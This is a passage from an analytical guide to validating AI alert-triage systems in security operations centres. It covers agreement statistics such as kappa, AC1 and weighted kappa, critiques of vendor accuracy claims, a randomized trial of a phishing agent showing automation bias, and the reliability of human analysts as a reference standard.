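When attacks are rare, kappa can be misleadingly low even though analysts agree on almost every alert. Suppose two analysts review 300 alerts and each calls one an attack, but not the same one. They agree on 298 of the 300, or 99.3%, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. If they had picked the same alert, kappa would have been 1.

In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models for analysing maps and satellite images. On one attribute they agreed on 13 of 14 models, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were the same.

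Kappa also changes with the base rate of attacks, even when the AI's error rates stay the same. The table below shows this for an AI that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly escalates 1% of harmless alerts, assuming the analysts' labels are correct.

| Share of alerts that are attacks | Agreement rate | Kappa | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 94.5% | 0.89 | 99% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.62 | 48% |
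| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.15 | 8% |

As attacks become rarer, the agreement rate rises and kappa falls sharply. Two SOCs with different rates of attack therefore can't use kappa to tell which has the better AI.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa calculates the chance rate from all the ratings, as though the raters had made every one at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. The last column of the table partly supports Kraemer's side. At a base rate of 0.1%, only one in twelve of the AI's escalations is an attack, so the low kappa reflects a real difficulty.

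A low base rate also makes it easy to excuse a bad result. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, found a kappa of 0.000 in some samples where one annotator had given every item the more common answer. The study attributes this to the skewed data and treats the high raw agreement as evidence of reliability. That may be right for those annotators, but an AI that closes every alert would also produce high agreement and a kappa of zero, so neither number can show whether a rater examined the cases.

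One way to test whether the rarity of attacks explains a low kappa is to calculate the highest kappa possible given how many alerts each side called attacks. In the first example, the analysts called 100 alerts attacks and the AI called 140. If the AI's 140 had included all of the analysts' 100, kappa would have been 0.83. It was actually 0.16, so the rarity of attacks explains little of the shortfall. *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026), a study on mapping wheat fields from satellite images, similarly attributes its low kappa only partly to the dominance of one class.

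### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1. *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, presents it as a "paradox-resistant" alternative to kappa. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates the chance rate differently. For two possible answers, the chance rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of alerts called attacks, averaged over the two sides. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this rate can never exceed 0.5, so a common answer doesn't push it towards 100% as it does with kappa.

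AC1 gives a more sensible result than kappa when two careful raters rarely have anything to disagree about. In *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), two people with finance training judged 1,290 pairs of successive trades by AI agents, deciding whether the two trades in each pair were consistent. They gave the same label 94.5% of the time, and most pairs were consistent. Kappa was only 0.49, but AC1 was 0.94. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) also cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample when one answer was rare.

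For triage, though, AC1 brings back the problem that kappa was meant to solve. In the example of 10,000 alerts, *p* is 1.2%, the chance rate is about 2.4%, and AC1 is 0.98. The AI that closes every alert gets 0.99. Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 can be positive even when raters choose independently of the evidence. The effect is large when attacks are rare. Two raters who each label a random 1% of alerts as attacks would have an expected AC1 of about 0.98.

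Readers should not interpret an AC1 of 0.98 as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying that scale to AC1. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance, because kappa and AC1 measure different things and a team could otherwise pick whichever makes agreement look better.

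### Which figures to report together

The choice of measure can change which AI looks best. Suppose a SOC compares the AI from the first example with one that closes every alert and with a more cautious one. The cautious AI escalates 90 of the 100 alerts that the analysts call attacks, along with 290 that they call harmless. Suppose too that an unnecessary investigation takes one analyst hour and a missed attack does as much harm as losing 100 analyst hours.

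| | Closes everything | First example | Cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Recall | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Precision | none escalated | 14% | 24% |
| Cost of errors, in hours | 10,000 | 8,120 | 1,290 |

The agreement rate and AC1 both rank the three AIs in exactly the wrong order. The 100-hour figure is invented, but the result hardly depends on it. The cautious AI's errors take the least time to deal with as long as a missed attack takes more than about 3.2 times as many hours as an unnecessary investigation.

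A validation report should therefore start with the full table of four counts, so that readers can calculate any of these measures. If the team checked a larger share of some kinds of alert than of others, the report should also give estimates weighted to the real mix of alerts.

Recall and precision come next, with confidence intervals. If the 10,000 alerts are a random sample of the AI's work, the 95% interval in the first example runs from about 13% to 29% for recall and from about 9% to 21% for precision. If the analysts had found only ten attacks and the AI had caught two, recall would still be 20%, but its interval would run from about 6% to 51%. These intervals account for chance variation in the sample but not for mistakes by the analysts.

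The report should weight errors by their consequences. The team can measure these in hours, money or points on a simple scale, but it should fix the weights before seeing the results and show whether other plausible weights would change the conclusion. The report can also include kappa to check whether the AI does better than chance, but kappa doesn't show which kinds of mistake the AI makes.

### CrowdStrike's 98%

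CrowdStrike sells security software and runs a SOC service, Falcon Complete. In February 2025, it announced that its triage system, Charlotte AI, had "a more than 98% agreement rate" with the decisions of Falcon Complete's analysts (CrowdStrike, 2025). The company had trained the system on millions of real triage decisions, drawing on years of that team's work.

In a press release the same day, CrowdStrike called the result "over 98% accuracy" and explained in a footnote that accuracy meant matching the team's decisions. CrowdStrike's datasheet, *Charlotte AI*, has the same headline and footnote, and the company's product page still advertises a "decision accuracy" above 98%. A customer who skips the footnote could easily conclude that the system is wrong about fewer than 2% of alerts.

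In these documents, CrowdStrike does not state how many alerts it compared, how it selected them, or what share of them the analysts called attacks. It also does not state whether the analysts decided before seeing the AI's answer, or how many of the disagreements were missed attacks.

The missing base rate matters most, because without it 98% agreement could mean excellent recall or none at all.

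An AI trained on a team's decisions can learn the team's mistakes, and will then agree with the team when both are wrong. Comparing the AI with that team is still valid if the test uses alerts the AI has not seen, but the comparison can't reveal the mistakes they share.

CrowdStrike has also not made clear whether the 98% comes from analysts reviewing the AI's decisions or from decisions they made independently. Independent decisions would be stronger evidence, because analysts reviewing the AI's decisions know its answer when they judge it. In a longer account of its methods, CrowdStrike (2025) describes Falcon Complete analysts reviewing and scoring the AI's decisions as part of their daily work, and the company later wrote that every triage action by those analysts helps train its models.

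CrowdStrike has a reasonable case for using its own team as the benchmark. Falcon Complete's analysts handle real intrusions for a living, and an AI that reproduced their decisions on new alerts would be useful to a customer without analysts of that standard. The company publishes its definition of accuracy, though only in a footnote, and customers decide which actions to automate. CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* (2026) describes how the company rotates its test sets and keeps the people who build evaluations separate from those who build products. It also warns that a score of 97% can hide a serious problem if the remaining 3% contains related attack paths, which is a good argument for publishing the breakdown behind the 98%.

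### A lower score that may be better

CrowdStrike researchers have published much fuller results for another triage model in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026). They trained it on 388,336 Windows alerts labelled by people at a large SOC, then tested it on 42,686 alerts from a later week. The model matched the human label 82.6% of the time.

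The 82.6% is much lower than 98%, but the base rate was also very different. The researchers' scores for several other models imply that about 61% of the test alerts were malicious. If the new model labelled a similar share malicious, its kappa would be about 0.63, compared with 0.16 for the imaginary AI with 98% agreement. The 82.6% doesn't refute the claim for Charlotte AI, since it comes from a research model and covers only one kind of alert.

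For auto-closing, the model's accuracy on the alerts where it was most confident matters more. Analysts told the researchers that they would be comfortable with automatic closure if 98% of the closed alerts were benign. The researchers set a confidence threshold that met this target on two weeks of data, but in the following week only 90.8% of the alerts that met the threshold were benign. Assuming that 61% of that week's alerts were malicious, the model would have closed roughly 1,100 malicious alerts, compared with about 220 at the 98% target.

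Khanna and colleagues report this drop and recommend continued monitoring and recalibration. CrowdStrike's blog post about the research, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, does not mention it. The post's results table lists 98% precision for closing false alarms on the test set, and the text describes a 43-point improvement over a simpler model "at the same high precision". But the simpler model had a precision of 98.3% on the test data, so part of the improvement came from accepting more wrong closures.

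When a note from CrowdStrike's threat hunters is available, the model also receives it as evidence. These specialists search for intruders that automated tools miss, and the researchers originally prompted the model to prioritise their note. For those alerts, agreement with human labels partly measures how well the model can read the threat hunters' assessment.

### Severity ratings and sets of labels

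Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch equally, which makes it unsuitable for severity ratings. Weighted kappa counts larger mismatches more heavily:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa, with the commonly used quadratic weights, counts a mismatch of one level as 1, two levels as 4 and three levels as 9. Suppose analysts rate 100 incidents as low, medium, high or critical, with 25 at each level, and two AIs each match 80 of the ratings. The first AI is one level out on the other 20, while the second rates ten critical incidents as low and ten low incidents as critical. If both AIs use each level 25 times, ordinary kappa is 0.73 for both, but weighted kappa is 0.92 for the first and 0.28 for the second.

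The raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* never differed by more than one level on how easy the models were to access and deploy. Their weighted kappa was 0.91, higher than their unweighted kappa.

Weighted kappa with quadratic weights gives the same penalty for rating a critical incident "low" as for rating a low incident "critical". Most SOCs would find the first mistake far more serious. SOCs should therefore report the full grid of ratings alongside weighted kappa, or at least the number of critical incidents that the AI rated low.

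Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the team can choose how to measure the distance between two answers. It also handles any number of reviewers and missing ratings, so it suits a SOC in which six analysts each review part of the sample.

When an answer is a set of labels, the agreement rate depends on the distance used to compare answers. Suppose an AI and an analyst each list three techniques an attacker used, chosen from a catalogue of 200, with none in common. If we count every technique both left out as a match, they agree on 194 of the 200, or 97%. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which it shows, but they all agree it isn't a horse, so adding more animals to the list raises the agreement rate. A distance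 such as Jaccard's compares the labels both chose with the labels either chose, so it would give the AI's and the analyst's lists an overlap of zero.

### Written reports

Two good investigation reports can have almost no sentences in common, so reviewers need a scoring guide that defines what a report has to get right. With the guide, reviewers make a series of smaller judgements about each report, and the team can then calculate agreement on each judgement.

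A scoring guide that rewards convincing prose is inadequate. Khanna and colleagues gave a model the correct answers and had it write reasoning as if it had worked them out itself. A second model scored how genuine the reasoning looked on a five-point scale, from 1 for a generic or truncated answer to 5 for a systematic analysis that cited specific evidence. The researchers kept examples that scored 3 or more for training. The scale served that purpose, but the high scores went to explanations written to fit an answer the model already had.

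Liu and colleagues offer a better template, although they studied share trading. For each trade, they listed the important facts from the material available at the time, without looking at the AI's report, and fixed the list before checking what the report had left out. They separately checked for invented or distorted evidence. Two annotators agreed well on both, with kappas of 0.95 for omissions and 0.90 for misused evidence.

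Both checks were necessary. At least one found a problem at 714 of the 1,070 points where the AI agents traded, but both found one at only 185. The agent with the best return in the test, 10.8%, still had some gap in evidence, record-keeping or consistency at 68% of its trading points.

A SOC could do the same with an intrusion. Before opening the AI's report, a reviewer would use the logs to list the facts the report must contain, such as how the intruder got in, which accounts they used and what data they took. The reviewer would then mark each fact as present, missing or wrong, and check the report's other claims against the logs. The team could report the AI's recall (the share of required facts it found) and precision (the share of its claims that the logs support).

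## Does seeing the AI's answer change the reviewer's judgement?

Agreement between the analyst and the AI is evidence about the AI only if the analyst would have reached the same decision without it. An analyst who can see the AI's answer may rely on it, which can cause two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for flaws, describes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. In a SOC, an analyst might suspend an innocent accountant because the AI called the login an attack (commission), or overlook a thief because the AI called the login harmless (omission).

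Errors of omission do more damage to validation, because the main reason to review auto-closed alerts is to find attacks the AI missed. If seeing its answer leads reviewers to miss the same attacks, the review will make the AI look safer than it is.

### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that sorts emails employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside the company to three groups. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. Another group of 59 received their emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts, but did not know that an AI was involved. The control group of 52 received theirs in random order and had no help.

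The emails came from a random selection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers studied them in depth and judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The trial scored both the analysts and the agent against those judgements.

The agent got all 93 right, so Bono planted errors to test whether analysts would catch them. To simulate a missed attack, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached an explanation suited to a harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

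Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of which were attacks. The agent's verdict was wrong on one attack and one harmless email, so its precision and recall were both 80%. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" ones and 95% of the "harmless" ones were correct.

Without help, the control group had an average precision of 0.42 and recall of 0.79, so more than half of the emails they flagged were harmless and they missed about a fifth of the attacks. Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 percentage points higher than the rest. Bono suggests this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. A SOC choosing reviewers should therefore ask how recently they have done the task as well as how senior they are.

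The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer, depending on whether they had seen the agent's verdict.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, verdict seen | Wrong answers, control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless (correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Attack | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |

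When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. Each analyst had one such email, so these percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 46.

Correct verdicts also prevented mistakes. Analysts who saw a correct "harmless" verdict wrongly flagged the email 14% of the time, compared with 35% in the control group. Seeing a "harmless" verdict made analysts less likely to flag an email, whether or not the verdict was correct.

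Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect on analysts' mistakes. Analysts who saw the verdicts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails, and Bono concludes that they were not accepting "malicious" verdicts without checking. That is plausible, since such a verdict gives an analyst something specific to check, such as a suspicious link. But the 95% interval for the effect of a wrong "malicious" verdict runs from about 13 points fewer mistakes to 24 points more, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

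Seeing the agent's verdicts has a large effect on the agreement measured in validation. If a team had used these analysts to check the agent's 20 "harmless" verdicts in each queue, those who saw the verdicts would have agreed with about 84% of them and the control group with about 63%, although the agent's verdicts were the same for both groups.

### How far to trust the result

Microsoft was testing its own product, although the finding about missed attacks does not favour it. The 46% comes from only 56 decisions on ten doctored emails. Bono removed 13 participants who scored below 40%, and reports that removing them did not change the overall findings. Each analyst took part in a single session, so the trial can't show whether people grow more trusting or more wary after months with the agent.

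The order of the emails may also have affected the results. Analysts who saw the verdicts got the planted attack that the agent had missed somewhere in the last 20 emails, after a run of five that the agent had called malicious. In the control group, it could appear anywhere. The group that had the agent's order without its verdicts would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's comparison of error rates leaves that group out.

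Pay may have mattered too. Analysts earned $35 to $85 for a good-faith attempt, depending on their speed rank multiplied by their accuracy rank. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that incentives are one cause of over-reliance on AI, and reports an experiment with 180 people in which a different incentive scheme significantly reduced it. Bono's scheme rewarded speed, but it also gave four times as many accuracy points for recognising an attack as for recognising a harmless email. Analysts in a real SOC have a queue to clear, so some time pressure is realistic.

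### Does anyone need to review the "harmless" verdicts?

In normal use, the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless, and no analyst sees them. Microsoft has since extended the agent to some cloud and identity alerts, where it closes alerts it classifies as false alarms in the same way. Bono argues that the trial supports this arrangement because analysts who review "harmless" verdicts will probably agree with them.

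This overstates the case, since 54% of the analysts who saw the wrong "harmless" verdict still caught the attack. The trial's figures give a rough idea of what different arrangements would catch if the agent's own recall were 80%:

- If analysts review only the emails that the agent calls malicious, they confirm 88% of the attacks among them, and overall recall is about 70%.
- If they also review the "harmless" emails with the verdict visible, recall rises to about 81%.
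- If they review the "harmless" emails without seeing the verdict, and do as well as the control group, recall rises to about 87%.

At the trial's pace, the extra reviews take about 36 minutes for every 20 "harmless" verdicts. (The paper's table gives the times in seconds, but the figures only make sense as minutes.) Analysts would also wrongly flag about three of the 19 emails that really are harmless if they could see the AI's verdict, and nearly seven if they couldn't. An organisation that receives hundreds of reports a week could reasonably decide not to review every closure.

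A security team would still need to know how many attacks the agent was closing, and it can't learn that from the analysts' tendency to agree. If analysts agree because they have seen the agent's verdict, the obvious response is to hide it. Blind review of a random sample takes far less work than reviewing every closure, and Bono's result gives no reason to skip it.

Hiding the verdict also makes a clean sample stronger evidence. Adjusting for the share of planted attacks each group caught would raise the earlier bound of about 1% from 300 clean closures to about 1.2% for the control group and about 1.9% for analysts who saw the verdicts.

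### How much the effect varies

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The studies that did find bias among experts working in their own field found much weaker evidence of it.

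This is mildly reassuring for a SOC, but the effect was large in Microsoft's trial, which also used professionals. Some of them, particularly the more senior ones, may not have been familiar with triaging reported phishing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier tasks, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

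The cadets were students, so long professional experience can't explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain it, but they didn't test that, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, so people who resist an AI's mistakes don't necessarily use it well.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Their performance improved overall, but in about 7% of assessments they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice from the AI. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors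 larger.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found only 12 AI-assisted observations, or 0.2%, in which adopting an erroneous AI answer made a doctor's judgement worse. This figure is not directly comparable with Microsoft's 46%, because 0.2% is a share of all AI-assisted observations, while 46% is a share of the attacks that the agent had wrongly called harmless. Each Microsoft analyst had only one such attack among 25 emails, so the 29-point difference in that trial is only about 1.2% as a share of all emails. For a SOC worried about missed attacks, the share of the AI's mistakes that reviewers repeat is the more useful figure.

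### Why even sensible reliance is a problem

The analysts in Microsoft's trial knew that 95% of the AI's "harmless" verdicts were correct, so it was reasonable for them to give those verdicts some weight. Doing so may improve analysts' decisions in daily work, but it also makes those decisions unsuitable as an independent check on the AI.

The effect is easiest to see with numerical ratings. Psychologists measure how far advice moves a person's estimate with the weight of advice:

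weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. In their experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's first estimate.

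Suppose an analyst working alone would give an incident a risk score of 80 out of 100, and the AI gives it 40. If the analyst sees the AI's score and weights it equally with their own, they record 60. The gap between the AI's score and the analyst's score it is checked against falls from 40 points to 20, even though the AI has not improved.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead reviewers when the AI explains its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to accept both the AI's correct suggestions and its wrong ones.

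Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, found a similar effect in simulated alert triage. The 12 analysts and 12 students made the right decision 71% of the time with short written explanations, and 82% of the time with a confidence bar and optional reasoning underneath. The novices sometimes accepted fluent explanations uncritically. The study is small and Rajhans works for a security vendor, but it suggests that the style of an explanation can change the decision, so a blind review has to hide the AI's written summary too.

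### Why override and approval rates are poor validation data

Many SOCs already have thousands of records of analysts accepting or changing an AI's answer, collected at no extra cost. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) preferred AI that assists with triage to AI that automates it, so these records will keep accumulating. The override rate may differ from the AI's error rate, because seeing the AI's answer can change the analyst's judgement.

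The override rate depends on the reviewers as much as on the AI. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *f* is the share of its correct answers that reviewers override, and *d* is the share of its wrong answers that they override, then

override rate = (1 − *e*) × *f* + *e* × *d*

For the "harmless" verdicts in Microsoft's trial, the agent's error rate (*e*) was 5%. Analysts overrode 14% of its correct answers (*f*) and 54% of its wrong ones (*d*), which gives an override rate of about 16%. More than four-fifths of those overrides were mistakes by the analysts. If the agent's error rate had doubled to 10%, the override rate would have risen only to 18%. If tired analysts had overridden half as many correct answers and half as many wrong ones, it would have fallen to 8%, and a manager might have concluded that the agent was improving.

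A field study shows how hard real records are to interpret. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for a university SOC and examined 108 tickets that analysts had chosen to handle with it. Analysts reused some or all of the AI's text on 91% of the tickets, but their verdicts matched the AI's on only 67%. In most of the mismatches, one of the two verdicts was uncertain. The verdicts contradicted each other outright on seven tickets, so a third measure, which counts only outright contradictions as disagreement, would put agreement at 94%.

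None of these figures is an error rate. In all seven contradictions, the AI had classified the activity as malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Banstola and colleagues considered only one a clear mistake by the AI and the other six matters of judgement. In two other cases, analysts deleted a recommended action because somebody had already taken it, and a simple count of overrides would have included both.

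No analyst changed a verdict from benign to malicious. The AI may have missed no attacks in the 38 tickets it called benign, or nobody may have looked hard enough to find one. The records don't show which, and Banstola and colleagues warn that the analysts were not independent judges of the AI's accuracy.

The effort needed to disagree can also lower the override rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. In Microsoft's product, analysts who disagree have to choose a new classification and give a reason, while those who agree don't have to do anything. The review procedure described earlier, in which analysts fill in a form only when they find a problem, creates the same incentive.

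Override rates are more useful for checking the reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends looking at how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals. If approval has become a formality, the AI has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy allows.

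### Deciding before the verdict appears

One remedy that works in daily triage is to make analysts record a decision before the AI's answer appears. *Trusting the Tool* calls this a cognitive forcing function and cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche likewise report that people use AI more appropriately if they form their own view first and then test it against the AI.

The system has to lock the answer the analyst gives before seeing the AI's, and the validation has to use it. The SOC acts on the final answer, which the analyst gives after seeing the AI's. People can still move from a right answer to a wrong one at this stage, as the cadets did in about 8% of cases where the AI misled them. Comparing the two answers shows how often the AI changes people's minds and, once the correct answer is known, whether the changes were improvements.

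This method takes longer than approving the AI's answer, and analysts may put little effort into a first answer they know they can change. The SOC can check for this by comparing the accuracy of first answers with that of fully blind reviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which would at least make agreeing as much work as disagreeing.

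### Planting errors

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. The team deliberately changes the AI's answer in some cases, as Bono did, and counts how many of these the reviewers catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends a similar test for people who approve an AI's actions, in which the system blocks any planted action before it takes effect.

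A team can also use the results to correct its estimates. Suppose reviewers who can see the AI's verdicts find ten missed attacks in a sample and catch 11 of 20 planted ones. Their catch rate is 55%, so the sample probably contains about 18 missed attacks. This estimate is rough. With only 20 planted cases, the true catch rate could be from about 34% to 74%, so the sample could contain about 14 to 29 missed attacks. The estimate also depends on the planted attacks being as hard to recognise as the ones the AI misses.

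Planting errors doesn't stop analysts from relying on the AI's answer, and on its own it doesn't show how often the AI is wrong. It therefore works best as a check on another form of review, although a SOC can also run planted cases as an ongoing programme.

### Hiding the verdict altogether

Blind review is the best way to obtain the reference judgement, because the AI's answer can't influence an analyst who never sees it. The analyst doesn't need to remember to be sceptical, and the team doesn't need to estimate how much the AI influenced the judgement.

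However, analysts can still be inaccurate when the verdict is hidden. In Microsoft's trial, the control group flagged about 11 of every 25 emails, although only five were attacks. The agent had flagged about four of those 11. A team that treated the control group's answers as correct would have estimated the agent's recall at about 33%, when it was actually 80%. Using the answers of analysts who saw the verdicts would have given 56%, which is closer partly because those analysts copied the agent.

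Most of the shortfall comes from harmless emails the unaided analysts mistook for attacks. An adjudicator can correct many of these mistakes by examining the emails the analysts flagged, without seeing the agent's verdict. Attacks the analysts missed are harder to find, because the analysts' answers don't distinguish them from harmless emails.

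## How reliable are experienced analysts as the standard?

Experienced analysts can be wrong even in a blind review. Before using them as the standard, it helps to know whether they agree with each other, with their own earlier decisions, and with the facts. Good results on one of these don't guarantee good results on another. In an experiment with *ContextBuddy* (2025), an AI assistant for investigating alerts, 13 people working without the assistant judged a harmless alert that a detection tool had flagged as an attack, and all 13 wrongly called it an attack.

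### Several analysts, the same alerts

Few researchers have given the same alerts to several working SOC analysts and compared the answers. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, blame the shortage of experiments partly on how hard it is to get access to security professionals, whose work is sensitive.

Researchers often use substitutes for experienced analysts. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) presents a way to measure a SOC's performance by injecting attacks into its data, but the participants in its experiment were students. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) relies on simulation and leaves the experiment with people to future work. *SIR-Bench* compares its AI agent with typical rates for analysts, who it says catch 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, but it attributes these figures only to "SOC operational data".

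The most direct evidence comes from *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026), which involved four analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company. Three of them triaged the same 2,000 past alerts without seeing any AI scores or earlier verdicts. The table compares their answers with the original verdicts of the company's analysts, who had classed about half of the alerts as threats.

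| | Alerts escalated | Recall against original verdicts | Precision against original verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst 1 | 62% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Analyst 2 | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| Analyst 3 | 24% | 25% | 51% |

The average kappa between pairs of analysts was −0.02, which is no better than chance. They disagreed partly because some analysts escalated more readily than others. But if all three had ranked the alerts in the same order and differed only in their thresholds for escalating, their average kappa would have been about 0.45, so they must also have disagreed about which alerts looked more suspicious.

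Analyst 2's precision was below the roughly 50% expected from escalating alerts at random. Analyst 2 seems more likely to have had a different idea of what deserved escalation than to have been careless. The instructions may have allowed this, since analysts were asked to mark each alert "escalate", "dismiss" or "needs more info" as they normally would. Ghifiardi and Rachman interpret the near-zero kappa as evidence that alerts are hard to triage consistently unless an AI ranks them first, but the lack of a shared rule could explain it just as well.

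Ghifiardi and Rachman's study is weak evidence about careful review. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, or less than a second and a half per alert, so the analysts must have judged many alerts in bulk. On two other batches, agreement between pairs of analysts had kappas of 0.59 and 0.42. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It describes one batch as entirely threats, but the share is about 40% in its results table.

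### Scoring the same vulnerability twice

The evidence on vulnerability scoring is better because thousands of organisations use the same published system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An evaluator answers eight questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity label from "none" to "critical".

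*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2024) surveyed 196 active CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience, each of whom scored four vulnerabilities. The survey concentrated on three of the eight CVSS questions, ones that experts had said cause arguments, so the results probably overstate how inconsistent CVSS scores are in general.

One question is whether the attacker works over the network or locally. For a flaw in Chrome that a malicious PDF could trigger, about 70% chose "network", which matches the official guidance, and 30% chose "local". For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 40% chose "network", although the correct answer under the guidance is "local".

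Another question, called Scope, is whether an attack can affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five vulnerabilities where the researchers examined this question, about 60% of participants answered no and 40% yes. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For the Chrome flaw, answering yes instead of no raises the score from 8.8 to 9.6 and changes the label from "high" to "critical".

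The correct answer was yes for two of the five, so the majority was wrong on those two. Adding reviewers would only have made the panel more likely to reach the wrong answer on them.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two they had not seen before. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the repeated vulnerabilities a different severity label. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The severity went up in 27 and down in 24, so the participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

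Wunder and colleagues again picked difficult cases, and answers on ordinary ones would probably change less. Still, the participants' inconsistency limits how well an AI can score. An AI that reproduced every participant's first answer exactly would have matched only 57% of the same people's answers nine months later.

### Why narrow tasks with written rules score higher

Agreement is much higher when people label threat reports, which describe how an attacker operated. In *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators matched sentences in 150 reports to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Two people labelled each report independently, and their kappa was 0.76.

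The annotators worked from a 20-page guide with examples of borderline cases. They first practised on five reports, and anyone whose kappa with the agreed answers was below 0.60 got feedback before starting. When two annotators disagreed, a third decided and had to cite the catalogue's definition.

This annotation task is easier to do consistently than triage. Both annotators read the same text, whereas two SOC analysts may open different logs. The catalogue defines each technique, but many SOCs have no equally precise definition of an alert worth escalating. The annotators also didn't have to consider the consequences of a mistake. Most of their remaining disagreements arose where the rules left room for judgement, such as when a sentence described two actions or only implied the technique.

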